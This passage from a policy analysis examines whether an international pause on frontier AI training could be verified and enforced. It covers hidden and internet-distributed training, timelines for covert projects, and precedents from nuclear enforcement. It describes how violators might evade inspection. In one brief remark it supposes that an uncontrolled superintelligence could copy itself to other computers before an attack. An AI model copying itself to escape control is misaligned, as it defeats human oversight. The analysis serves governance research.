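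*Is a pause enforceable?*, a short summary of the work, states the result more simply, saying that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This rule is useful but leaves out time. Ten thousand chips can complete a run of any size if they run for long enough, and better methods shorten the time needed.

### Why other studies are more hopeful

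Several studies from 2025 reach more optimistic conclusions about verification, mainly because they concentrate on chips whose location inspectors already know. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six layers of checks on large-scale AI development and use, so that a cheat who defeated one layer would still face the others. The measures include security features on the chips, separate monitoring devices, cameras and protection for whistleblowers. Some of this technology still needs research and development, so an agreement that started tomorrow could not have all six layers.

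To find undeclared chips, Baker and colleagues would ask suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment for their records, since a data centre needs many components besides chips. They would also have inspectors compare declared data centres with their plans, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear plants, to check for secret rooms containing extra chips. But they concede that a well-hidden site would be hard to find with satellite images and similar methods if its staff kept it secret.

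*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) relies on a similar combination, which includes inspectors, cameras, a register of chips, satellites, electricity records and human intelligence, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. The two studies conflict less with the July 2026 analysis than they seem to, because a government could be nearly certain, as Baker and Harack hope, that its rival was following the rules at its declared data centres, and still not know whether the rival had declared them all.

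Advisers to the United Nations (2025) recommended verifying compute partly because inspectors can measure it and partly because only a few companies have enough of it. The second reason becomes weaker as AI methods improve and chips go missing.

Location tracking could also make the search for hidden sites less important, because chips that report their location are hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips probably aren't secure enough, and that an owner might make them report false locations. Another difficulty, raised by a reader of *Is a pause enforceable?*, is that many supporters of a pause would let people keep running existing models, so inspectors couldn't treat a busy data centre as suspicious in itself.

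### Many small sites in place of a large one

A violator might avoid having to hide a large site by training a model on chips in different places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A big company can link several of its own data centres, or many participants can pool their machines over the internet without central control.

Splitting a training run across linked data centres doesn't do much to hide it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible run on about a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Together the sites would use 10 gigawatts, and each would be among the facilities that use the most power on Earth. Companies are interested in spreading out training because no single place can easily supply that much electricity.

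Training over the internet is a more serious concern for a pause. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. They were still about a thousand times smaller than the largest runs by leading companies, which were growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

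The author thinks scattered training could technically work at the largest scale but is unlikely to reach it this decade, because the participants would run out of chips. At its peak, the protein-simulation project Folding@home, the largest volunteer project of its kind, could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's could reach about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

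Two runs from 2026 show how far it has come.

| | Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Pluralis-8B (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 72 billion parameters | 8.6 billion parameters |
| Training text | about 1.1 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| Training compute | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Time that 10,000 H100s would need at 40% utilisation | 33 hours | under 2 hours |

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes its training run as the largest collaborative run of this kind so far. The run used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, a leading model from 2025, and less than half of what Scher and colleagues would prohibit. *Agora* (2026) describes a run closer to the idea of training on home computers, in which 330 volunteers, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model in 40 days. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, about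 nineteen H100s could have done the same work in the same time. The volunteers therefore supplied little more computing power than Scher and colleagues would let a single laboratory keep without inspection.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a frontier training run using only consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Nobody could recruit that many in secret, but the share would fall as methods improved. If the compute needed halved every year, the share would fall about a thousandfold in ten years, to between 0.005 and 0.01%. With several billion devices in use, that would still be hundreds of thousands of machines. Consumer devices would also become faster and more numerous, so Plan A proposes limiting their production or redesigning their chips if output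 approaches twice today's level.

A state or company with its own AI chips could evade a pause more easily than a crowd of volunteers could. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed every proposed compute threshold using only sites too small for the rules to cover, and recommends better chip tracking, limits on memory as well as speed, and rewards for whistleblowers. Rahman works at MIRI, which also wrote the draft with the sixteen-chip limit.

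Scattering chips makes satellites much less useful, but it increases the number of chips a violator needs. By Epoch AI's rough extrapolation, a training run spread over 10,000 places would need six times as much compute as one in a single data centre. A violator would also have more buildings to rent, more people to trust and more purchases to explain. The number of chips it can obtain unnoticed therefore limits a scattered project, so preventing new chips from going missing matters even more than finding large buildings.

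### How many years the margin lasts

Suppose that inspectors reliably find every site above a certain size. A hidden project below that size becomes dangerous once better methods have reduced the compute needed to what its chips can supply in about a year. The time until then is:

years = ln(compute needed ÷ compute a hidden site supplies in a year) ÷ ln(yearly fall in the requirement)

A hidden site with 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can supply about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. Nobody knows how much compute dangerous AI needs. If we assume 10²⁸ FLOP, about twenty times the compute that trained Grok 4, the requirement is about 79 times what the site can supply in a year. If the requirement halves each year, it will come within the site's annual supply in a little over six years.

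The table repeats this for other sizes and rates. The slowest rate, 1.3, is roughly the pace of improvements to the learning method alone. Adding better data brings the rate close to 2. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of 3, and the best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is 10.

| Largest site that stays hidden (H100-equivalents) | FLOP in a year | Requirement falls 1.3× a year | 2× | 3× | 10× |
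|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 8 years | 3 years | 2 years | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 17 years | 6 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 25 years | 10 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| 16 | 2 × 10²³ | 41 years | 16 years | 10 years | 5 years |

A hidden site of a million H100-equivalents, the upper limit from ownership records, would leave no margin, because it could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in less than a year with existing methods.

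Slowing progress extends a pause more than detecting smaller sites does. Finding sites a tenth as large would be very hard for inspectors, and it adds about two years if the requirement falls threefold a year. Slowing that fall to 1.3-fold a year makes every margin in the table about four times as long. The same improvement in detection then adds almost nine years, so the two measures reinforce each other. This is a strong argument for restricting research, if the restrictions do slow progress.

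Rahman estimates how well the ban might work. After corresponding with the draft's authors, Rahman assumes that under their agreement methods would still improve by 50% a year and chips by 6%, because the ban would slow progress without stopping it. At those rates, the margin is about nine years for 10,000 chips and four and a half for 100,000. Both are far short of the decades that Scher and colleagues say a halt might need.

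The assumed 10²⁸ FLOP could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. Each factor of ten lengthens or shortens the time needed by nearly nine years at 1.3× a year, just over three at 2×, two at 3× and one at 10×. If the true figure is 10³⁰, a site of 10,000 chips would need 13 years at 2× a year. If it is 10²⁶, the site could do the training today in under ten months. Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A hidden site of this size could repeat that run in about six months if its operators had comparable methods and data.

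The choice of one year for the training run matters less. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little sense at today's pace, because a developer who started later could overtake them with better chips and methods. A pause would slow those improvements and make longer runs more worthwhile. Rahman puts the practical limit under a strict agreement at about two years. If the computing needed halves every year, a two-year run could start a year earlier than a one-year run but would finish at the same time. If it falls by a factor of 1.3 a year, the two-year run would finish about a year and a half sooner.

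### What would shorten or lengthen these times

The table assumes that the violator's computing power stays constant, but a site that could replace its chips with better ones would get more computing from the same building and electricity. If chips did a third more work per watt each year, which is close to the recent pace, the margin for a site limited to 10 megawatts would fall from 17 years to 8 at the slowest rate of progress in methods, from 6 to about 4½ at 2×, and from 4 to 3 at 3×. Better chips shorten the longest margins most, so an agreement that counts on slow progress in methods also has to stop work on better chips or keep them away from outsiders.

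If a hidden project can't get replacement chips, the margin grows, because chips break down and a project that needs to wait 17 years may have few left by then. If a tenth of them failed each year, the margin for 10,000 chips would grow from 17 years to about 28 with methods improving by 1.3× a year, the slowest rate, but only from 6 to 7 with methods improving by 2×. If nearly a quarter failed each year, improvement of 1.3× a year would never make up for the loss.

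Most outsiders would also start with worse methods than the leading companies have. A project whose methods are a tenth as efficient needs ten times as much compute, which adds about three years at 2× a year and two at 3×. It would also need chips for experiments, and if it could spare only a quarter of its compute for the final training run, that would add another two years at 2×. An isolated group might also improve more slowly. If its compute requirement halved every two years instead of every year, the six years would become more than twelve.

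A violator could escape most of these handicaps by stealing or copying someone else's work. A leaked training method immediately closes part of the skill gap, and an open-weight model supplies pretraining that the project would otherwise have to do itself. If starting from such a model cut the remaining compute by nine-tenths, the margin at 2× a year would shrink by three years. AI systems could also speed up research. If they doubled its pace, the margin for 10,000 chips at 2× a year would fall from about six years to three.

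A single discovery that cut the requirement tenfold would shorten the margin by about three years if progress is 2× a year, and by almost nine if it is 1.3×. The 17-year figure is the least reliable in the table because it depends on 17 years of slow progress with no surprises.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need more than ten years. By the formula above, the same chips would be enough after about eight months at 2× a year. The estimates differ because the formula counts only the final training run, while the AI Futures Project counts the research that has to come first, which a small project does slowly. The longer estimate is more realistic if the violator must invent the methods itself, but the formula is closer if the violator can take them from published papers, stolen code or an AI that already knows how to do the research.

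Time also helps the inspectors, because the longer a hidden site runs, the more likely they are to find it. Suppose they have a 15% chance each year of finding a particular site, through a defector, an intercepted message or a suspicious purchase. They would have a 62% chance of finding it within six years and a 94% chance within 17. But if there were five independent projects, the chance of finding all of them within six years would be only about 9%.

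## Whether a project outside the agreement could be stopped once found

Finding a hidden AI project is useful only if someone can stop it before it finishes. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the response would start with sanctions and move on to cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. Governments have tried measures of each kind against nuclear programmes, and police have broken up private groups that sold or made weapons of mass destruction. The table shows how long each attempt delayed its target.

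| Case | What others detected, and when | What they did | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1992: more plutonium production than it had declared | agreed a freeze in 1994; broad UN sanctions from 2006 | about eight years from the freeze; none obvious from the sanctions |
| Iran | 2002: an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz | sabotaged centrifuges, around 2010 | estimates range from almost nothing to two years |
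| Iran | the same programme, by then under inspection | agreed limits in 2015 | time to make uranium for one bomb rose from 2–3 months to about a year |
| Iran | uranium enriched close to bomb grade | bombed three sites in June 2025 | about six months |
| Iran | uranium that inspectors could no longer locate | went to war in February 2026 | none, by the US estimate in May 2026 |
| A. Q. Khan's network | sales of nuclear technology, which intelligence agencies followed for several years | seized a shipment in 2003; Pakistan confined Khan in 2004 | helped end Libya's programme; came too late for Iran and North Korea |
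| Aum Shinrikyo | November 1994: traces of sarin near its compound | raided it on 22 March 1995 | ended production, two days after the cult's worst attack |

### North Korea and the limits of sanctions

North Korea admitted nuclear inspectors in 1992, and their samples showed that it had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but a war would have put Seoul under artillery fire. The United States negotiated instead, and North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted until late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and in October 2006 it tested its first bomb.

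The UN Security Council imposed broad sanctions within a week of North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 and tightened them until 2017. North Korea tested five more bombs in those years. By 2025 it had about 50 warheads, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

Sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and the harshest ones came after it already had them. MIRI calls North Korea a good example of how the world can treat a country that acquires dangerous technology, because most other countries responded with crippling sanctions. Those sanctions may have deterred others from building nuclear weapons, but the example is discouraging for a pause because punishing an outsider after it had built superintelligence would be no use.

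Sanctions would also do little to stop such a state from getting money. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, roughly five times the price of 10,000 H100s. Refusing to sell such a state chips should work better than trying to impoverish it. Countries can also impose chip controls without going through the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action.

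### What sabotage, a deal and bombing did to Iran's programme

An Iranian exile group revealed the Natanz nuclear plant in 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and several rounds of sanctions followed. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 and about 19,000 by 2013. The sanctions probably helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but it kept expanding its nuclear programme for years while they were in force.

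Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It broke about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) estimates that these were about 11% of the centrifuges the worm could have hit. Stuxnet was probably the most sophisticated cyberattack carried out up to that time, and it took years to prepare.

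The 2015 deal achieved more. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, gave up 98% of its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection. But in May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in bombs. By 2024 American officials thought it could produce enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon in a week or two. An AI agreement could end the same way, even with perfect inspections, if a new government disliked its terms.

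In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's three known working enrichment plants. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* reports that American estimates of the time Iran would need to build a bomb rose from 3–6 months to 9–12 months after the strikes. Those estimates cover building the whole weapon, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2015 deal's figure of one year, which covers only the uranium.

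The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. They killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about 40 senior officials, according to Oleksandr Bulin (2026) of the Ukrainian news site Babel. Iran choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil. In May, after two months of war, American intelligence agencies still thought Iran needed nine months to a year to build a bomb. The Straits Times' sources said this was partly because the United States had mostly attacked conventional military targets. Analysts added that few nuclear targets remained that bombs could easily destroy.

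The main obstacle is Iran's stockpile of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors think about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, but they haven't been able to check since the 2025 strikes. American officials have considered sending soldiers to seize it. The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* estimates that retrieving and disposing of it would probably take weeks if not months and require special machinery and protective suits. Soldiers would have to hold the site throughout.

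The strikes may still have delayed Iran for longer than these estimates suggest, because the estimates assume that Iran is trying to build a bomb as fast as it can. If it had started right after the June 2025 strikes, it should have finished by the middle of 2026. The IAEA's director general told the Security Council in late October that inspectors had seen no attempt to repair the bombed sites, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. The attacks may have frightened Iran out of rebuilding, or it may be working somewhere else, since it has kept inspectors out of most of its nuclear sites.

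Losing the inspectors was a serious setback. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that in November the IAEA said it didn't know exactly where an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan was, or whether it held nuclear material. Iran's nuclear chief says the country built underground sites because of the threat of attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Bombing one AI project could likewise drive the next one underground and end any inspections the outsider had allowed.

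American intelligence analysts also concluded in July that continuing strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council again. In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Arms Control Association expected nothing to follow, because Russia and China had voted against the report and can veto action in the Council. The Council's sanctions had come back into force in 2025, but the committee that oversees them was paralysed, as Kossaify reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026). If China had joined an AI pause and meant to enforce it, it would vote for action against a project outside the agreement,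 but Russia might still vote against.

### Private sellers and a cult with a laboratory

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s, he and a network of foreign businessmen sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network had workshops and trading companies in countries including Malaysia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. American and British intelligence agencies watched it for years before acting, partly to learn who else was involved.

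In October 2003 the United States and Britain had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials removed thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya was already negotiating with both governments, and two months later it gave up its weapons programme. A. Q. Khan, whose network had supplied the parts, had no army, but he lived in Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state that regarded him as a hero. Pakistan put him under house arrest in 2004 but pardoned him, and never let foreign investigators question him.

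Swiss investigators later found electronic copies of nuclear weapon designs on computers belonging to members of the network. Nobody could determine who else had copies. Seizing the ship had kept the centrifuge parts from Libya, but no similar operation could recover the files. Enforcers of an AI pause could likewise seize chips, but they could not be sure of recovering every copy of a trained model.

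Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best-known example of a private group trying to build such weapons itself. It had about 10,000 members in Japan, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and trained scientists. It began trying to make biological weapons in 1990. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, but it had grown a harmless vaccine strain, and neighbours complained only of the smell. None of the cult's biological attacks is known to have killed anyone.

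The cult had more success with sarin, a nerve gas. In June 1994 members released some in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, and the police wrongly suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. In November the police found traces of sarin in soil near the cult's compound. But Japan had no law against making sarin, and the police were wary of moving against a registered religious organisation. They eventually planned a raid for 22 March 1995. The cult expected the raid, and on 20 March it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring thousands.

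Aum's failures with anthrax suggest that money and qualified staff are not enough to make a biological weapon, because growing and spreading a dangerous strain also takes practical skill. Training a large AI model takes practical skill too, but a private group, unlike Aum, can start with something that already works by downloading an open-weight model. The group could also ask the model for help with the remaining work.

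Japan's police shut the cult down within weeks of deciding to act. They had lost four months because the evidence was ambiguous and the law did not fit the threat. A government that joined a pause could avoid part of this delay by making unlicensed training a crime before anyone attempted it, as Scher and colleagues propose.

### Destroying the data centre may leave the model

Chips are in some ways an easier target than a hidden stock of uranium. A data centre needs power and cooling, and an attack on either can stop it. Ten thousand H100s come in about 1,250 servers, which an attacker could destroy without having to remove them. A coalition that controlled the chip supply could then make the chips very hard to replace.

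Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying data centres is not a practical defence, because construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. They are describing the world's largest supercomputers, and they acknowledge that smaller underground sites are easier to cool. A site for 10,000 chips would be far smaller, and North Korea and Iran have both dug large military sites into mountains.

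The trained model is harder to destroy. Developers regularly save copies during training so that they can continue after a fault, and a few hard drives can hold the files for even a very large model. Suppose a project with 10,000 H100s needs a year for its training run, and an attack destroys the site after nine months. If the project has 2,000 comparable chips elsewhere and a recent copy, then:

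time to finish = 10,000 chips × 3 months ÷ 2,000 chips = 15 months

The attack has delayed the project by a year. Without a saved copy, the project would have to start again, which would take five years. An attack that also destroyed the saved copies would delay the project almost five times as long, but an attacker could seldom be sure of having found them all. If the project had no spare chips, it would have to wait until it could get some.

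An attack achieves much less after training ends, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The outsider could move the model to a small cluster, sell it or publish it. A superintelligence that its makers couldn't control might also have copied itself to other computers before anyone attacked. Enforcers therefore have to act while training is still under way, which may give them less than a year. By comparison, the United States first struck Iran's nuclear site at Natanz 23 years after the site was discovered.

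Iran's uranium also survived the destruction of the plants that made it, but unlike a saved model, it can't be copied. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, told Reuters that the assassinations of Iranian scientists had made it less certain that Iran could build a working bomb, because "know-how certainly can be destroyed". Losing scientists would set an AI project back less if a saved model could do much of their research.

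Cyberattacks might avoid some of these problems. An attacker who secretly corrupted a training run could ruin the saved copies as well as the current model, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training is so unpredictable that sabotage could look like an ordinary fault. MIRI replies that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and could go back to an earlier copy. In the tabletop exercises the MIRI author had seen by April 2025, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both, but neither cyberattacks nor missile strikes ever stopped AI development. A coalition could expect more success against one poor outsider than two superpowers had against each other, but MIRI's evidence suggests that it should plan on delaying a project rather than stopping it.

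### Whether great powers would risk a war

Most published argument about attacking AI projects concerns the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that rival states use threats of sabotage to deter one another from building superintelligence. They had the United States and China in mind, but several objections to their proposal also apply to a coalition enforcing a pause.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project would be credible. China would have to risk nuclear war to sabotage an American project, because the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination. Most people also regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile attack on a data centre as outrageous. And AI improves in small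 steps, none of which clearly justifies a war.

*Refining MAIM* makes the same point about small steps. It adds that a government can't easily use the threat of attack to obtain inspections if it needs inspections to know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit.

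In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that either superpower would need nuclear weapons to destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. A country that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could prevent the attack. Mazarr, who works at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government, fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia.

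Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics mostly describe dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, whether or not governments adopted the deterrence proposal. They don't think a threat needs an exact trigger. Nobody has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, but the threat has worked without that precision. The trigger they propose is a large fleet of AIs developing the next generation without human help. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave enough time to intervene. They add that even a rival that kept going would have to spend money protecting itself, and that its refusal to negotiate would help justify stronger measures.

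Three months after the 2025 strikes, they compared their proposal to American action against Iran. The war since then supports the comparison in that two governments did use force to stop a programme they feared. It also supports their critics, because Iran imposed a heavy cost on the world economy despite having no nuclear weapons and few allies willing to fight for it. The United States has never bombed North Korea's nuclear sites, before or after North Korea got nuclear weapons. Iran and North Korea differ in other ways too, but a government that wants to build AI undisturbed could reasonably conclude that it should get nuclear weapons first.

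The objections about small steps and large numbers of targets are less serious for a pause agreement than for a contest between superpowers. A treaty sets a limit on training, so a run above it is a definite violation even if nobody knows how dangerous the model will be. MIRI favours this kind of trigger, and would rather governments acted when someone gathers the chips than when AI begins to improve itself. A poor outsider may also have only one large site. But even a poor outsider can have nuclear weapons, and attacking one that does is no less risky when the violation is definite.

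Intervening earlier also means acting on weaker evidence of danger and sometimes striking the wrong building. A mistaken strike would kill people and make other governments less willing to support the next one.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* compares three scenarios and finds the probability of war low in absolute terms. Attacks seem more likely when a country wants to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than when it wants to prevent someone else's. A coalition that had stopped its own development would have no monopoly to preserve, so by the study's analysis it would be less likely to attack. Its members might be more willing to fight if they feared that any superintelligence would escape control, but only if that fear were strong enough for them to accept heavy losses.

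Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States scatter, hide and harden its own AI facilities so that no attack could succeed. This could make a crisis between them less dangerous, but it conflicts directly with a pause, which requires each government to see the other's data centres and be able to respond to any misuse.

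### Which outsiders each measure can reach

| Outsider | Sanctions and chip controls | Cyberattacks | Seizure | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor state without nuclear weapons | chip controls slow it; general sanctions may not | can delay it | mainly shipments on the way | can destroy a site that has been located, at the risk of a regional war |
| Nuclear-armed state | the same, unless it makes its own chips | can delay it, with some risk of retaliation | mainly shipments on the way | probably too dangerous |
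| Rich state that trades widely | strongest effect, but it may already own enough chips | can delay it | needs its consent | possible, but costly if it has powerful allies |
| Company that has moved abroad | can freeze its assets and put pressure on its host | can delay it | works if the host agrees | carry the same risks as attacking the host |
| Private group | can block purchases and payments | of little use against scattered chips | police can raid it once they find it | unnecessary if the host cooperates |

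The coalition can stop most private groups only if the government where they operate can police its territory and has a law to enforce. A group in a failed state or under a hostile government's protection, which Khan had and Aum did not, is much harder to reach.

A rich state outside the agreement is the most exposed to economic pressure because it depends on trade with the coalition's members. But the pressure would have to work before the state finished training its AI, and sanctions on Iran took years to bring it to serious negotiations. Against a small state without nuclear weapons, the coalition could combine chip controls with sabotage and, if those failed, a strike. If the state had few spare chips, this might delay it by several years, longer than the 2025 bombing appears to have delayed Iran.

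The coalition could do little to stop a nuclear-armed outsider beyond restricting its access to chips, sabotaging the project, or offering it enough to agree to stop. The main precedent for such an offer is North Korea's nuclear freeze, which held for eight years even though the government was cheating in other ways. The United States or China would be even harder to stop if it broke the agreement, because each has nuclear weapons, a large stock of chips and many data centres. The other country could expose the violation and sabotage some of the sites, but its most credible threat would be to resume its own development, which would end the pause.
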